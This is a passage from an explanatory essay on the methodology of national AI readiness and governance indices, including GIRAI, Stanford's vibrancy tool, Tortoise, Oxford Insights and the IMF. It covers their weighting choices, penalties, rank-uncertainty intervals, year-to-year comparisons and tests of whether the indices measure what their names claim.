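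Under these weights, a country that scores 80 for policy, 80 for enabling conditions and 0 for civil society gets 72 overall, eight points less than if it had also scored 80 for civil society. Adeleke and colleagues say they gave civil society a low weight partly because it influences policy indirectly and partly because the data are uneven. They hope to raise the weight as the data improve.

Other index makers also give less weight to areas with poor data. Fattorini and colleagues considered education and responsible AI relatively important to a country's AI vibrancy but gave them lower weights because the data covered some countries better than others. Tortoise likewise reduced the weights of indicators with many gaps. This limits the effect of bad data, but the weights no longer reflect how important each area is, and the areas that are hardest to measure, including most safeguards, count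 least. An index maker could instead weight each area by its importance and publish a wider margin of uncertainty.

GIRAI's grouping of indicators also gives them unequal weights that few readers will notice. The five dimensions count equally, and indicators share the weight of their pillar within a dimension. Cybersecurity shares its pillar with four other indicators, so it makes up 1.2% of the raw score. The percentage of electricity from low-carbon sources is grouped with fewer indicators and makes up roughly 3%, about the same as a country's policies on human oversight of AI. In the audit, leaving out low-carbon electricity changed countries' ranks more than leaving out any other indicator. A country can score well on it by having hydroelectric dams, which are very little evidence of how its government handles AI.

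The second edition also replaced a form of multiplication with addition. In the first edition, Adeleke and colleagues used general conditions as coefficients to adjust the pillar scores. These conditions are now a separate pillar, which is easier to interpret. However, a country that scores 90 for enabling conditions gets 27 points towards its total even if it has no AI policy and no civil society engagement. V-Dem's conditional formula would avoid this because good conditions would count for more once a country had policies for them to support.

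### GIRAI's penalty for harmful systems

After calculating the raw score, Adeleke and colleagues reduce it if their researchers have documented government AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk.

| Documented cases | Reduction | Final score if the raw score is 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70.0 |
| 1 | 4% | 67.2 |
| 2 | 7% | 65.1 |
| 3 | 9% | 63.7 |
| 4 or more | 10% | 63.0 |

A country with a raw score of 70 and four such systems ends up with 63, still higher than a country with a raw score of 60 and no documented cases. The first country could also get back to 70 while keeping all four systems, by passing binding laws on four or five policy topics where it had none.

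Adeleke and colleagues say in their summary of the method that the penalty stops strong performance elsewhere from offsetting governance failures. In their technical annex they say, more accurately, that strong performance cannot *fully* offset them. They apply the penalty at the end so that the pillar scores keep their meaning and readers can see the penalty's effect. This is sensible because anyone can remove the penalty and recover the raw score.

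The size of the penalty is harder to defend. The first case lowers a raw score of 70 by nearly three points and the fourth by less than one. A percentage reduction also takes more points from countries with better safeguards. Four cases lower a raw score of 70 by seven points but a raw score of 20 by only two. If mass biometric surveillance is incompatible with a government's obligations, as Adeleke and colleagues maintain, a country that practises it should not be able to make up the lost points with guidelines and training courses.

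However, a much larger penalty would make the ranking worse, because it would mainly lower the scores of open countries, where researchers find more cases. Unequal detection may even justify subtracting less for each additional case, since a fourth known case can reflect a persistent press as much as a worse government. The evidence isn't good enough to support a penalty that would match the principle. GIRAI would do better to leave the documented cases out of the total and list them beside each country's score, with a note on how easy such cases are to find there.

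### Letting readers choose the weights

Fattorini and colleagues set the default weights for Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool by asking four senior members of their team to choose weights separately and taking the median. Users can change the weight of each indicator and pillar on a slider from 0 to 10, and the tool recalculates the ranking. By letting users do this, the team acknowledges that a weight is partly a value judgement, since an investor and a human rights lawyer have no reason to want the same ranking.

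In an index with such sliders, a user who set safety readiness at 10 and capability and deployment at 8 each would put the invented Country B ahead of A, by 60 to 59.2. But the sliders change only how much of one indicator makes up for a shortfall in another. A user who thinks no amount of capability makes up for missing safeguards can't build that view into the score, because the tool always takes an arithmetic mean.

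Users can also choose weights to get the result they want. The OECD's Better Life Index lets people weight eleven topics, such as housing, health and safety. *Rank-optimal weighting* (2016) calculates the weights that would give each country its best possible rank in that index. A government could do the same with an AI index and announce the result, so a rank based on custom weights means little unless the weights are published with it. Most people never change the default weights. When India's minister said at Davos that the country ranked third, he was using the default ranking, for which four people at Stanford had chosen the weights.

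### The reworked Tortoise index

Researchers in Brazil tried to reduce the role of personal judgement in Tortoise's Global AI Index. Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, took the 2023 data for 62 countries and kept Tortoise's seven criteria. Tortoise had given them these weights:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Research | 26% |
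| Commercial ventures | 24% |
| Talent | 15% |
| Development | 14% |
| Infrastructure | 11% |
| Operating environment | 6% |
| Government strategy | 4% |

Several of the criteria overlap. Research correlates at 0.86 with commercial ventures and at 0.85 with development. Campello and colleagues argue that a weighted sum therefore counts some of the same success two or three times, and that research, which overlaps most, should not have the largest weight.

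Their alternative, the Choquet integral, lets criteria interact. A simplified example with two criteria shows how it works. If they overlap, part of the weight goes to whichever score is higher:

score = 0.3 × first + 0.3 × second + 0.4 × higher of the two

A country with scores of 90 and 30 gets 72 instead of the ordinary average of 60, because success on one criterion already shows most of what the other would show. If the two criteria are useful only together, the last part of the formula uses the lower score instead, and the country gets 48. The method can therefore allow more or less compensation for each pair of criteria, which neither kind of mean can do.

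Campello and colleagues set the interactions from the data. The more strongly two criteria correlate, the more they treat them as duplicates. This is the weakest step in their method, because correlated criteria can still measure different things. Large, rich countries tend to have both many researchers and many AI companies, but a country with excellent universities and no companies lacks something important. A formula that treats the two criteria as duplicates would penalize that gap too little. Whether one criterion can stand in for another depends on the purpose of the index.

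Campello and colleagues also tested the ranking without fixed weights. They drew weights at random many times, ranked the countries each time, and then ordered them by how often each country beat each of the others. The United States and China stayed first and second, while Britain fell from fourth to seventh. In a separate test, moving one percentage point of weight from operating environment to infrastructure made Canada and South Korea swap places.

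Drawing weights at random favours equal weighting, because each of the seven criteria gets about 14% on average. Government strategy therefore counts, on average, more than three times as much as in Tortoise's index, which gave it 4%. Campello and colleagues also test a version that draws random weights but keeps Tortoise's order of importance. This is a better test, because people can often agree that research matters more than a strategy document without agreeing on how much more.

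### Equal weights and no total

In 2023 the London think tank Chatham House criticised Oxford Insights for giving ten indicators equal weight in its index of government AI readiness, so that having an AI strategy counted as much as the rate of internet use. The complaint is fair, because equal weights are as much a choice as any others. A government can publish a strategy within months, but connecting most of a population to the internet takes years.

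The criticism applies to an early version of the index. A later version had 39 indicators in ten dimensions, according to Fattorini and colleagues, and the 2025 edition has 69 indicators in six pillars. A single strategy document now has less influence on the total. But having more indicators makes the weights harder to see, because each indicator's influence depends on how many others share its group, as with cybersecurity in GIRAI.

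Chatham House also noted that seven of the ten indicators came from other indices. An index maker who borrows another index also adopts its weights. GIRAI includes V-Dem's index of egalitarian democracy and the Global Peace Index, so a country's score for responsible AI depends slightly on the exponent of 1.585 in V-Dem's formula and on a panel's view of how much foreign wars should count.

An index maker can also publish separate scores without a total, as International IDEA's *GSoD Indices Technical Procedures Guide* (2026) describes for democracy. For the invented countries, this would mean publishing 90, 90 and 10 for A and three scores of 60 for B. An official would learn more from these scores than from either mean.

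Some users will still need to make a single decision, such as which countries should receive a grant. If the index maker provides no total, they will combine the scores themselves, perhaps with weights that nobody else sees. They could instead set a minimum score for each concept. A rule that required at least 40 for safety readiness would exclude Country A, however high its capability score, and A's government would know what to improve.

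## How certain a rank is, and whether a change is real

A rule that requires 40 points for safety readiness rejects a country with 39 and accepts one with 41, even if the index is too imprecise to show that the two differ. The gap could come from errors in the data, which can arise when Microsoft has to infer phone use from computer records. It could also arise because a stricter expert rated the lower-scoring country, or because the index makers chose one set of scales, weights and formulas when others were also defensible.

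Better records reduce errors in the data, and additional coders average out differences in strictness, but index makers must still choose a method. Evidence cannot establish how much a point of safety readiness should count relative to a point of investment, so two careful index makers with perfect data could still publish different rankings.

For data errors and differences between coders, an index maker can often estimate how likely two countries are to be in the wrong order. Suppose each of the two scores has a typical error of 2 points and the errors are unrelated:

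error of the difference = √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8

The gap of 2 points is smaller than this, and there is about a 24% chance that the country with 39 points is really ahead. Choices of method, such as the weights, can't be given a probability like this, because there is no true weight to compare the chosen one with. The index maker can only try the alternatives and see how far each country moves.

### From alternative methods to a rank interval

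A rank interval is the range of ranks a country receives under different defensible choices of method. The table ranks four invented countries using four methods, two with equal weights and two that give safety readiness half the total weight.

| Country | Capability, deployment, safety readiness | Arithmetic mean, equal weights | Arithmetic mean, safety 50% | Geometric mean, equal weights | Geometric mean, safety 50% | Rank interval |
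|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 90, 90, 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | [1, 4] |
| X | 60, 60, 60 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | [1, 2] |
| Y | 80, 50, 45 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | [2, 3] |
| Z | 45, 45, 50 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | [3, 4] |

W can come first or last because its scores are so uneven. If the index maker left out the geometric means, W's interval would shrink to [1, 3], although nobody would know anything more about W.

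Real indices have too many combinations to list like this. Michaela Saisana, Andrea Saltelli and Stefano Tarantola described the usual solution in 2005. A computer picks a scale, a set of weights and a formula at random, ranks the countries and repeats this thousands of times. The index maker then reports, for example, the range that contains 90% of a country's ranks. The computer can also draw each figure from within its margin of error and each expert score from within its range of uncertainty, so one simulation can cover uncertainty in the data, the expert scores and the method.

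Summaries of such tests can hide large movements. *How liveable are London's 15-minute neighbourhoods?* (2025), which applies a simplified version to 399 areas of the city, uses the average shift in rank:

average shift = sum of all changes in rank, ignoring their direction ÷ number of places ranked

An average shift in rank can hide a larger move by one country. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean, with equal weights, moves the invented countries by 1.5 places on average, but W falls by three. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores countries on how prepared they are for the possibility of sentient AI, reports that switching to a geometric mean moved countries by 1.13 places on average, but Italy dropped five, from 24th to 29th. Rank correlations, which equal 1 when two rankings are identical, can be just as misleading. Under the paper's most extreme change of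 weights, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.957 with the original, yet ten jurisdictions moved to a different tier.

### How few ranks the older indices can separate

Polity and Freedom House publish scores without margins of error. *Using NLP to measure democracy* (2015) gives the example of Uruguay, with a Polity score of 10, and Argentina, with 8. A reader cannot tell from the scores alone whether Uruguay was really more democratic.

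Treier and Jackman (2008), in *Democracy as a Latent Variable*, estimated the uncertainty missing from Polity's scores. They treated democracy as a hidden quantity and Polity's separate ratings as imperfect measures of it, much as V-Dem's model treats its experts' ratings. The resulting scores had considerable error, and Treier and Jackman concluded that many researchers had trusted Polity's precision too much.

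The size of the error matters for research as well as for rankings. If 20% of the variation in a democracy score is random error, a simple comparison of democracy and economic growth will understate the effect of democracy by about 20%. Researchers can correct for this only if they know how large the error is. *Breakdown Reliability for Saturated Fixed-Effect Inference* (2026) points out that V-Dem and the Unified Democracy Scores (which combine several older measures) include an estimate of the error for every country and year.

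Høyland, Moene and Willumsen (2009), in *The Tyranny of International Index Rankings*, extended the idea to three famous indices: the Human Development Index, Freedom House's index and the World Bank's Doing Business index, which ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. The *Journal of Development Economics* published the final version of the paper in 2012. Their model describes each indicator as follows:

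indicator = constant + (sensitivity × country's underlying performance) + error

An indicator's sensitivity is how well it distinguishes good performers from bad ones, and the model estimates it from the data. If every indicator puts the countries in the same order, the model assigns almost no uncertainty to the ranking. The more the orders differ, the wider the range of ranks for each country.

| Index | Countries with at least a 5% chance of being in the true top ten | Countries with at least a 5% chance of being in the true bottom ten |
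|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index | 31 | 22 |
| Freedom House | 17 | 16 |
| Doing Business | 20 | 20 |

Iceland, Norway, Canada and Australia were the top four countries in the Human Development Index for 2007, but none had more than a 75% chance of belonging in the top ten, and the chance that all four belonged there was less than a third. Freedom House's index separated countries better over most of its range, but seven countries had the maximum score on every indicator, so the data gave no basis for ranking them against each other.

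Doing Business had the least certain ranking. The World Bank had praised Georgia for reaching 18th place, Saudi Arabia for 23rd and Mauritius for 27th. Høyland and colleagues calculated 95% ranges of 14th to 60th for Georgia, 18th to 74th for Saudi Arabia and 21st to 86th for Mauritius. Singapore and New Zealand were almost surely in the top ten, but more than 100 of the 181 countries were hardly distinguishable.

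These ranges assume that all the indicators reflect one underlying quality, so the model treats any disagreement between them as noise. But a country can make it quick to register a company and expensive to dismiss a worker, and the figures for both can be accurate. If an index defines its concept as the sum of such parts, the disagreement reflects real differences within the country, and the model overstates the uncertainty of the country's rank. The model can also understate the uncertainty, because an error that affects all the indicators in the same way makes them agree.

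The University of Oslo's *Dubious rankings with great political significance* reports that Moene recommends dividing countries into groups instead of giving exact ranks. This avoids meaningless distinctions within groups, but not between them. It may be impossible to tell a country just below a boundary from one just above it, yet calling one "developing" and the other "leading" makes them look further apart than ranking them 21st and 20th. An index maker could mark the countries whose intervals cross a boundary.

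### What the GIRAI audit found

Adeleke and colleagues published an unusually detailed test of GIRAI's ranks, using 47 alternative models. Forty-two of the models cover every combination of seven ways of normalising the indicators, three sets of weights (GIRAI's own, equal weights and weights drawn at random within a set range) and two kinds of mean.

The other five models use only the order of the countries. Two take the median or average of a country's ranks on all the indicators. Two use the Borda method, which ranks the 135 countries on each indicator, gives the best 134 points and the worst none, and adds up each country's points. The last, based on the Copeland rule, compares countries in pairs. For example, a country that beats another on policy and civil society but loses on enabling conditions gets the combined weight of the two pillars it won, 0.7, and the other country gets 0.3.

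| Type of model | Number | Used for the published intervals? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear normalisation, arithmetic mean | 15 | Yes, without each country's best and worst rank |
| Non-linear normalisation, arithmetic mean | 6 | No |
| Geometric mean | 21 | No |
| Order of countries only | 5 | No |

Under the linear models, 32.6% of countries move five places or fewer and 65.2% move ten or fewer. These percentages closely match the widths of the published intervals, so they appear to describe the gap between a country's best and worst ranks with the extremes excluded. Even on this favourable measure, about a third of countries move more than ten places.

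Norway comes first in all the remaining models, and South Sudan comes last. Ranks in the middle are much less certain. About half of the countries from 46th to 90th have intervals wider than ten places, compared with less than a third of those above them and less than a quarter of those below.

| Country | Published rank | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | [1, 1] |
| United States | 27 | [21, 33] |
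| China | 42 | [40, 72] |
| Ukraine | 44 | [26, 49] |
| Kazakhstan | 70 | [69, 71] |
| South Africa | 77 | [48, 79] |

China's published rank is close to the best it gets in any of these models, while South Africa's is close to its worst. Weights are the likely reason, because Adeleke and colleagues found that they affect ranks more than linear normalisation methods do. Equal weights raise civil society's share of the raw score from 10% to a third, which probably helps South Africa, with its many independent campaign groups, and hurts China, which restricts them. Giving civil society more weight would therefore probably shrink or reverse the 35-place gap between the two countries.

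The intervals of the United States and China don't overlap, so the United States ranks higher in every model that remains after trimming. Overlapping intervals are harder to interpret. India, in 46th place, has an interval of [37, 55], and Vietnam, in 47th, has [37, 48]. India could still be ahead in every model if the same choices raise or lower both countries. GIRAI could publish a table showing, for each pair of countries, how many models rank one above the other.

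### What the intervals leave out

Adeleke and colleagues say they report only the linear models because these stay close to GIRAI's own method and give intervals that are easier to interpret. Leaving out the six non-linear models with arithmetic means probably matters little, since their results were close to the published ranking. But the reported intervals also exclude the hardest test of the ranking, the 21 models with geometric means. These moved the ranks most, mainly because many countries have zeros in the survey data and uneven scores across the pillars.

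There is a case for this, because an index maker who has decided that strengths should make up for weaknesses need not treat a formula built on the opposite assumption as equally valid. Adeleke and colleagues argue that such compensation is vital while countries are only beginning to govern AI. The geometric results also depend on the arbitrary 50 points that the auditors added to avoid zeros. But many readers want to know whether a country's rank depends on strengths that hide a weakness, and these intervals don't show that. GIRAI could publish the interval from all 47 models beside the narrower one so that readers can see how much difference the assumption makes.

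Dropping a country's best and worst ranks from 15 models leaves 13, and can hide the result from the model that a particular reader prefers. Adeleke and colleagues call the resulting ranges confidence intervals, but somebody chose the 15 models rather than sampling them at random, so the intervals have no known probability of containing a country's true rank.

All 47 models also start from the same evidence, so none of them allows for what the researchers failed to find. Suppose a researcher missed a binding law on human oversight that would have earned 15 of the 22 available points, or 68.2 out of 100. Human oversight is one of four policy topics in its dimension, policy makes up 60% of the dimension and the dimension makes up a fifth of the raw score:

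missing points = 68.2 ÷ 4 × 0.6 × 0.2 ≈ 2

If neighbouring countries were half a point apart, the mistake would lower the country by four places. At the same spacing, a government that keeps a surveillance system secret would rank about four places too high, because one documented case would take 4%, or two points, off a raw score of 50. China's interval of [40, 72] doesn't account for either kind of error.

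Simulations can include missing evidence if the index maker estimates detection rates. For a country with a weak press and no recorded case, the simulation could add a case in half of its runs. The resulting interval would depend on a guess about secrecy, but that guess is more plausible than the published interval's assumption that researchers found every case in every country.

Adeleke and colleagues describe the audit as independent but do not name an auditor. The auditors used an adapted version of the COIN Tool, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre's spreadsheet for testing indices. The Commission reports that the centre has carried out more than 100 audits, including those of the Global Innovation Index and the Corruption Perceptions Index. But anyone can download the tool from the Commission's *About COIN Tool* page, so using it does not mean that the centre audited GIRAI.

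Daniela Benavente, who co-wrote GIRAI's methodology, also co-wrote the tool's manual, the *COIN Tool User Guide* (Becker, Benavente and colleagues, 2019). Her expertise is a reason to trust the calculations, but it doesn't show that someone outside the project decided which models to run and which results to publish. GIRAI could clear this up by naming the auditor. In the meantime, outsiders can repeat much of the work because the project has published its data and scoring script.

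### Losing five places without changing

A country can fall in a ranking even when nothing about it has changed and every figure is correct. Suppose an invented country, K, comes 30th out of 60 in an AI index one year and 35th the next:

| What happened | K's rank afterwards |
|---|---|
| Last year's ranking | 30 |
| The index added ten countries, two of which score higher than K | 32 |
| The leading country doubled its AI investment, which changed the scale | 33 |
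| The makers added an indicator for supercomputers, and K has none | 34 |
| A statistical office corrected an old figure for one of K's neighbours | 35 |

A change of scale can reorder countries as well as lower their scores. Suppose an index averages scores for investment and education, and the lowest investment is zero. Country K scores 20 for investment and 50 for education, an average of 35. Country L scores 10 and 58, an average of 34. If the country with the most investment doubles it, min-max normalisation halves every other country's investment score. K then has 10 and 50, an average of 30, while L has 5 and 58, an average of 31.5. L overtakes K although neither country's investment has changed.

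Index makers can separate these effects by applying the new method to last year's data for the same list of countries. If K would have come 35th last year under this year's rules and with corrected figures, it hasn't declined. They could then print both last year's published rank and the recalculated one, and calculate the change from the recalculated one.

In Oxford Insights' latest edition, Iida and colleagues rank China eighth, up from 23rd in 2024, and attribute the rise to growing evidence of its research, models and chip industry. But they also broadened the index's focus from AI in public services to benefits to the public, which may suit China better, adopted a new framework and expanded the list to 195 countries. The January 2026 revision alone moved China by two places. Some of the 15-place rise is probably real, but nobody can say how much without a 2024 ranking on the new basis.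 The Philippines' seven-place rise, which made a headline in December 2025, was also measured across these changes.

### Three ways to treat past scores

GIRAI's makers changed their method just as much between 2024 and 2026, but they refuse to compare total scores because, as Adeleke and colleagues warn, a difference could come from the country or from the new method. They matched 14 of the new indicators to those of the first edition and compared only the things both editions recorded, which were whether a framework exists, its type and legal force, and whether there is at least one initiative. They didn't compare the number of initiatives, because the second edition's higher limit would raise the count even if governments did nothing new. The first edition had a single indicator for labour protection and the right to work, so they reclassified its evidence under two new ones.

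This is the right choice given their data. They couldn't fully rescore 2024 because the first survey had no questions on things like monitoring provisions. Even the matched indicators need some caution, since the first researcher may have missed a law that appears only in the second edition.

V-Dem instead reruns its model on the whole series with each yearly release, going back to 1789 for many countries. New experts and new vignettes change the model's estimate of how strict the older experts were, so a country's score for 1995 can differ between two releases. Users should therefore take both years of a comparison from the same release. The Institute for Economics and Peace also revises earlier years of the Global Peace Index when it corrects or replaces data, so a country's rank for 2015 may now differ from the one newspapers reported at the time.

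Recalculation gives users a consistent series, but it needs old data for every new indicator. It can also cause trouble when it changes a published score that a government has used to set a target or a donor has used to make a grant. Keeping every old release available, as V-Dem does, lets people check what a decision maker could have known at the time.

A consistent series still contains random error. If a country's score falls from 0.60 to 0.55 and each score has a typical error of 0.03, the answer depends on whether the errors are related:

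error of the change = 0.03 × √(2 × (1 − r))

Here, r is the correlation between the two errors. If they are unrelated, the error of the change is 0.042, and a fall of 0.05 could easily be chance. If the same five experts rate both years and are equally lenient each time, r may be as high as 0.9. The error of the change is then only 0.013, and the fall is unlikely to be chance. An index can therefore measure a change within a country better than the difference between two countries, provided it keeps the same experts, questions and sources.

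That advantage disappears if events influence the experts' judgement. *Reliable Panel Regression* (2026) warns that V-Dem's and Polity's coders read about the same coups, protests and economic crises that researchers later try to explain with their scores. An AI index would have this problem after a major accident. If a faulty system closed hospitals in March, experts would probably lower the country's safety readiness score for that year, even though it had just as few inspectors the year before, and they were just as poorly trained. The new score would be more accurate, but the drop would not reflect a real decline in readiness. Asking the experts to rate the previous year again would correct the series, though they might then exaggerate how obvious the weakness had been.

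## Testing whether an index measures what it claims

A country can keep the same rank under every defensible method and still have a misleading score, because the index may measure something other than its name suggests. If an "AI readiness" index really measured national wealth, Switzerland would come near the top whatever weights its makers chose. Researchers have four tests for this kind of error.

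| Test | Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Do the indicators cover the whole concept and nothing else? | An essential part has no indicator |
| Agreement | Do the scores match other measures of the same concept? | A low correlation |
| Separation | Do the scores differ from measures of other concepts? | A near-perfect match with, say, income |
| Prediction | Do the scores predict an outcome that the makers did not use as an input? | High scorers later do no better than low scorers |

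The coverage test requires only a list of an index's indicators. The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, a technical note on its index, lists about 30. Only one, a United Nations measure of research and patents in frontier technologies, directly concerns AI. General indicators can be fair signs of readiness, but they are poor measures of "regulation and ethics", a dimension that makes up a quarter of the score. That dimension combines opinions on how well a country's laws adapt to digital business with ratings of government effectiveness and accountability. "Quality of government" would be a more accurate name for it, because a country could ban every dangerous use of AI without directly gaining a point.

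Oxford Insights' index once had a similar problem. Tero Erkkilä (2023), in *Global indicators and AI policy*, found that only three of its 42 indicators were specific to AI: whether a country had an AI strategy, its number of AI start-ups worth over a billion dollars, and the number of AI papers its researchers published. In 2020 Oxford Insights tried out a separate index of responsible use in 34 countries. The United States and the United Kingdom did poorly on it, although both were near the top of the main ranking. Oxford Insights left the responsible-use index out of the following year's edition. It has since redesigned the main index, so Erkkilä's count no longer applies.

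### How far AI indices agree

Eduardo Levy Yeyati's *Are we ready for AI?* (2025) calculates how closely the scores of different indices correlate. The average pairwise correlation was 0.47 among five indices: those from Oxford Insights, the IMF, Stanford and Tortoise, and the OECD's Going Digital Toolkit, which covers digital technology in general. Adding GIRAI and the AGILE Index lowered the average to 0.33. The Inter-American Development Bank's version of the paper, *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), repeats both averages and concludes that the indices fundamentally disagree about what AI readiness is.

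| Pair | Main concepts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights and IMF | Readiness, readiness | 0.93 |
| Tortoise and Stanford | Capability, capability | 0.88 |
| AGILE and IMF | Governance, readiness | 0.72 |
| AGILE and Oxford Insights | Governance, readiness | 0.50 |
| IMF and Stanford | Readiness, capability | 0.32 |
| Tortoise and OECD Going Digital | Capability, general digital use | 0.05 |
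| GIRAI and Stanford | Governance, capability | −0.44 |

The two pairs of indices that measure nearly the same concept agree very well, which counts against Levy Yeyati's argument that these indices claim to assess the same phenomenon and contradict each other. The other eight of the original ten pairs have an average correlation of only about 0.36. A low correlation between capability and readiness indices is a good sign, because one would be redundant if it always matched the other. The averages of 0.47 and 0.33 combine pairs that should agree with pairs that should differ, so neither is evidence that the indices are bad.

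Levy Yeyati also compared parts of indices that have similar names. Six measures of innovation and research had an average correlation of 0.58, which he takes as a sign that indices disagree even about similar things. However, the IMF's innovation dimension includes tariffs and the free movement of capital, while Stanford's research score mostly reflects totals such as papers and patents. The correlation between these two is only 0.02, more because their similar labels cover different things than because of errors in the data.

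The disagreement about governance is more serious. GIRAI's governance score has a correlation of only 0.54 with AGILE's score for governance instruments, such as strategies and laws, and 0.32 with AGILE's score for governance effectiveness. Its correlation with the IMF's "regulation and ethics" dimension, which contains no AI rules, is higher, at 0.78. GIRAI's score therefore seems closer to the general quality of government than to AGILE's measures of AI governance, which is the opposite of what the agreement and separation tests require.

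Part of that gap may come from the countries compared. AGILE covers only 40, Stanford 36 and the OECD toolkit 44, while the IMF covers more than 170. Correlations tend to be lower in a group of similar countries, even when two indices agree just as well about each one. If the relationship is a straight line and the errors are equally large everywhere, then:

correlation in the group = u × r ÷ √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

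Here, r is the correlation across all countries and u is the group's spread of scores as a share of the full spread. A worldwide correlation of 0.90 would fall to 0.64 in a group with 40% of the full spread.

A single extreme country can have the opposite effect. Levy Yeyati correlated scores rather than ranks, and the United States is far ahead of everyone else in both capability indices. Suppose 35 countries have unrelated scores on two indices, with a standard deviation of 5 points on each. If a 36th country scores 60 points above their average on both, the correlation rises from zero to 0.80, but the rank correlation rises only to about 0.08. The United States may therefore account for much of the match between Tortoise and Stanford, and researchers should publish rank correlations alongside the ordinary ones.

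Ranks are hard to compare when lists differ in length. Estonia is 32nd in both Tortoise's and Stanford's rankings, but that puts it in the top half of Tortoise's 83 countries and near the bottom of Stanford's 36. Levy Yeyati reports a gap of 61 places between India's best and worst ranks, fourth at Stanford and 65th at the IMF, the kind of gap that caused the dispute at Davos. He also plots each rank relative to the length of its list. This helps, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because Stanford's shorter list consists mostly of countries that are strong in AI. The fairest comparison would rank only the countries that appear in both indices. The IMF advises against using its index to rank countries, because several of the indicators are people's perceptions.

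Levy Yeyati's figures also need checking. He dates the Oxford Insights data to 2023 and ranks China 23rd. New Business Age's *Nepal Ranks 150th in AI Readiness Index* puts China 16th in 2023, and Iida and colleagues put it 23rd in 2024. He writes that GIRAI barely correlates with the other indices, but his appendix shows a correlation of 0.79 between GIRAI's governance score and Oxford Insights' score for governance and ethics. One of his notes counts 306 countries outside Latin America and the Caribbean, far more than exist. His averages are best treated as rough until someone recalculates them.

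### Why high agreement can mislead

Democracy indices generally correlate highly, partly because they all give high scores to countries like Norway and low scores to countries like North Korea. If 40 countries scored 90 on two indices, another 40 scored 10 on both, and the remaining 20 had scores between 30 and 70 that were unrelated between the two indices, the correlation across all 100 countries would still be about 0.98.

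India is a real example. In 2021 V-Dem reclassified it as an electoral autocracy, while the Economist Intelligence Unit still called it a flawed democracy. Gretchen Casper and Claudiu Tufis showed in 2003 that highly correlated democracy measures can lead researchers to different conclusions even in the same statistical model. Users of AI indices should therefore also check the correlation within the middle group, since donors and advisers rarely need an index to distinguish countries as different as Singapore and South Sudan.

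Indices can also agree because their makers use the same data. Erkkilä traced the sources behind seven indices, three of them about AI. Ten organisations supplied 87% of the data in three older indices of competitiveness, innovation and talent, and the World Economic Forum alone supplied 42%. Oxford Insights relied entirely on existing data at the time. It took 26% of its indicators from United Nations bodies, 16% from indices linked to the Portulans Institute and 12% from the World Economic Forum. The Portulans Institute is a think tank that also co-produces the talent index.

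Erkkilä argues that such borrowing makes AI policy look like a continuation of older policies on economic competitiveness and leaves little room for ethics. Tortoise was a partial exception, because 72% of its data came from companies, including LinkedIn and GitHub, and much of it was specific to AI. Its categories still resembled those of the older indices.

Erkkilä's network shows which organisations supply data, but two indices can use different indicators from the same supplier. Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (2023) and the IMF's list share at least two identical inputs: the United Nations' rating of online public services and the World Bank's rating of government accountability. Both indices also count graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

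These three inputs explain little of the 0.93 correlation. Oxford Insights used 39 indicators that year and the IMF about 30. If all of them were equally weighted and otherwise unrelated, three shared indicators would produce a correlation of only 3 ÷ √(39 × 30), or about 0.09. The rest must come from different indicators that rise and fall together. Rich countries usually have faster internet connections, better regulators and more secure computer networks, so two indices built from these measures will agree whether or not either measures much that is specific to AI.

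### Do the scores add anything to income?

Levy Yeyati estimated how much of the variation in each index can be explained jointly by a country's income per person and whether the country is in Latin America or the Caribbean.

| Index | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Stanford | 3% |
| Tortoise | 18% |
| OECD Going Digital | 23% |
| AGILE | 33% |
| GIRAI | 36% |
| Oxford Insights | 39% |
| IMF | 43% |

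Stanford's ranking may still depend on economics despite its low figure. Its headline scores use totals, so it makes sense to compare them with the size of the whole economy. Levy Yeyati prints scores for five countries. The United States ranks first for vibrancy, followed by China, the United Kingdom, India and Estonia. The order by economic size is the same except that India and the United Kingdom swap places.

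In *Beyond the AI Divide*, a World Bank working paper, Pierre Mandon (2025) found a much closer link between the IMF's index and economic complexity, which measures how varied and sophisticated a country's exports and research are. Economic complexity explained 79% of the variation in the IMF's scores across 125 countries, leaving at most 21% for everything else, including AI policy and error. Mandon also found that conditions in 1960, such as life expectancy and the size of the economy, help predict a country's AI preparedness in 2023. This would be expected if the index mainly measures long-term development.

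The link looks weaker among 69 middle-income countries. Giving more weight to countries with larger populations, complexity explains 45% of the variation in this group, compared with 70% across all countries. Mandon suggests that policy matters more in middle-income countries, which may be true. But according to the formula for smaller groups, the correlation would fall by this much anyway if complexity varied 58% as much among these countries as it does worldwide.

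Mandon then looks for countries that score higher than their complexity predicts. These "overperformers" include Singapore, Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Rwanda, but not the United States, which scores about as predicted. The difference between a country's actual and predicted scores may reflect good policy, but it also includes whatever the complexity measure misses. Kazakhstan exports mostly oil, gas and minerals, which lowers its complexity and therefore its predicted score, so its high position may reflect its exports as much as its preparation for AI.

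A World Bank blog post on the study mentions Rwanda's Responsible AI Office and privacy laws. Neither is an input to the IMF's index, so they could have raised Rwanda's score only indirectly. Mandon also finds that regulation and ethics are an important part of overperformance at every income level. But the IMF's regulation and ethics dimension includes no measure of AI rules, so this finding is about government in general.

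An index that closely tracks income or complexity can still be right, because rich countries may really be better prepared. But to be worth using, it should improve on predictions made from a much simpler figure, such as income per person. Suppose income per person explains 60% of the variation in how many firms use AI two years later. If adding the readiness score raises this to 61%, a government could have used income figures alone. If it raises this to 75%, the index contains useful information that income doesn't.

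### Outcomes that are already in the score

A prediction test is unfair if the outcome, or something close to it, is already part of the score. Researchers call this contamination. It affected the well-known finding, from several studies, that civil war was most common in countries near the middle of the Polity scale, which were neither clearly democratic nor clearly autocratic. In *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War* (2008), the political scientist James Vreeland pointed out that Polity's coders took political violence into account when they rated participation, so a country could land in the middle of the scale because its factions were already fighting.

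When Vreeland removed the ratings of participation and kept those for how a country chooses its chief executive and limits that person's power, the pattern in the earlier studies disappeared. But the remaining score left out political participation, an important part of democracy.

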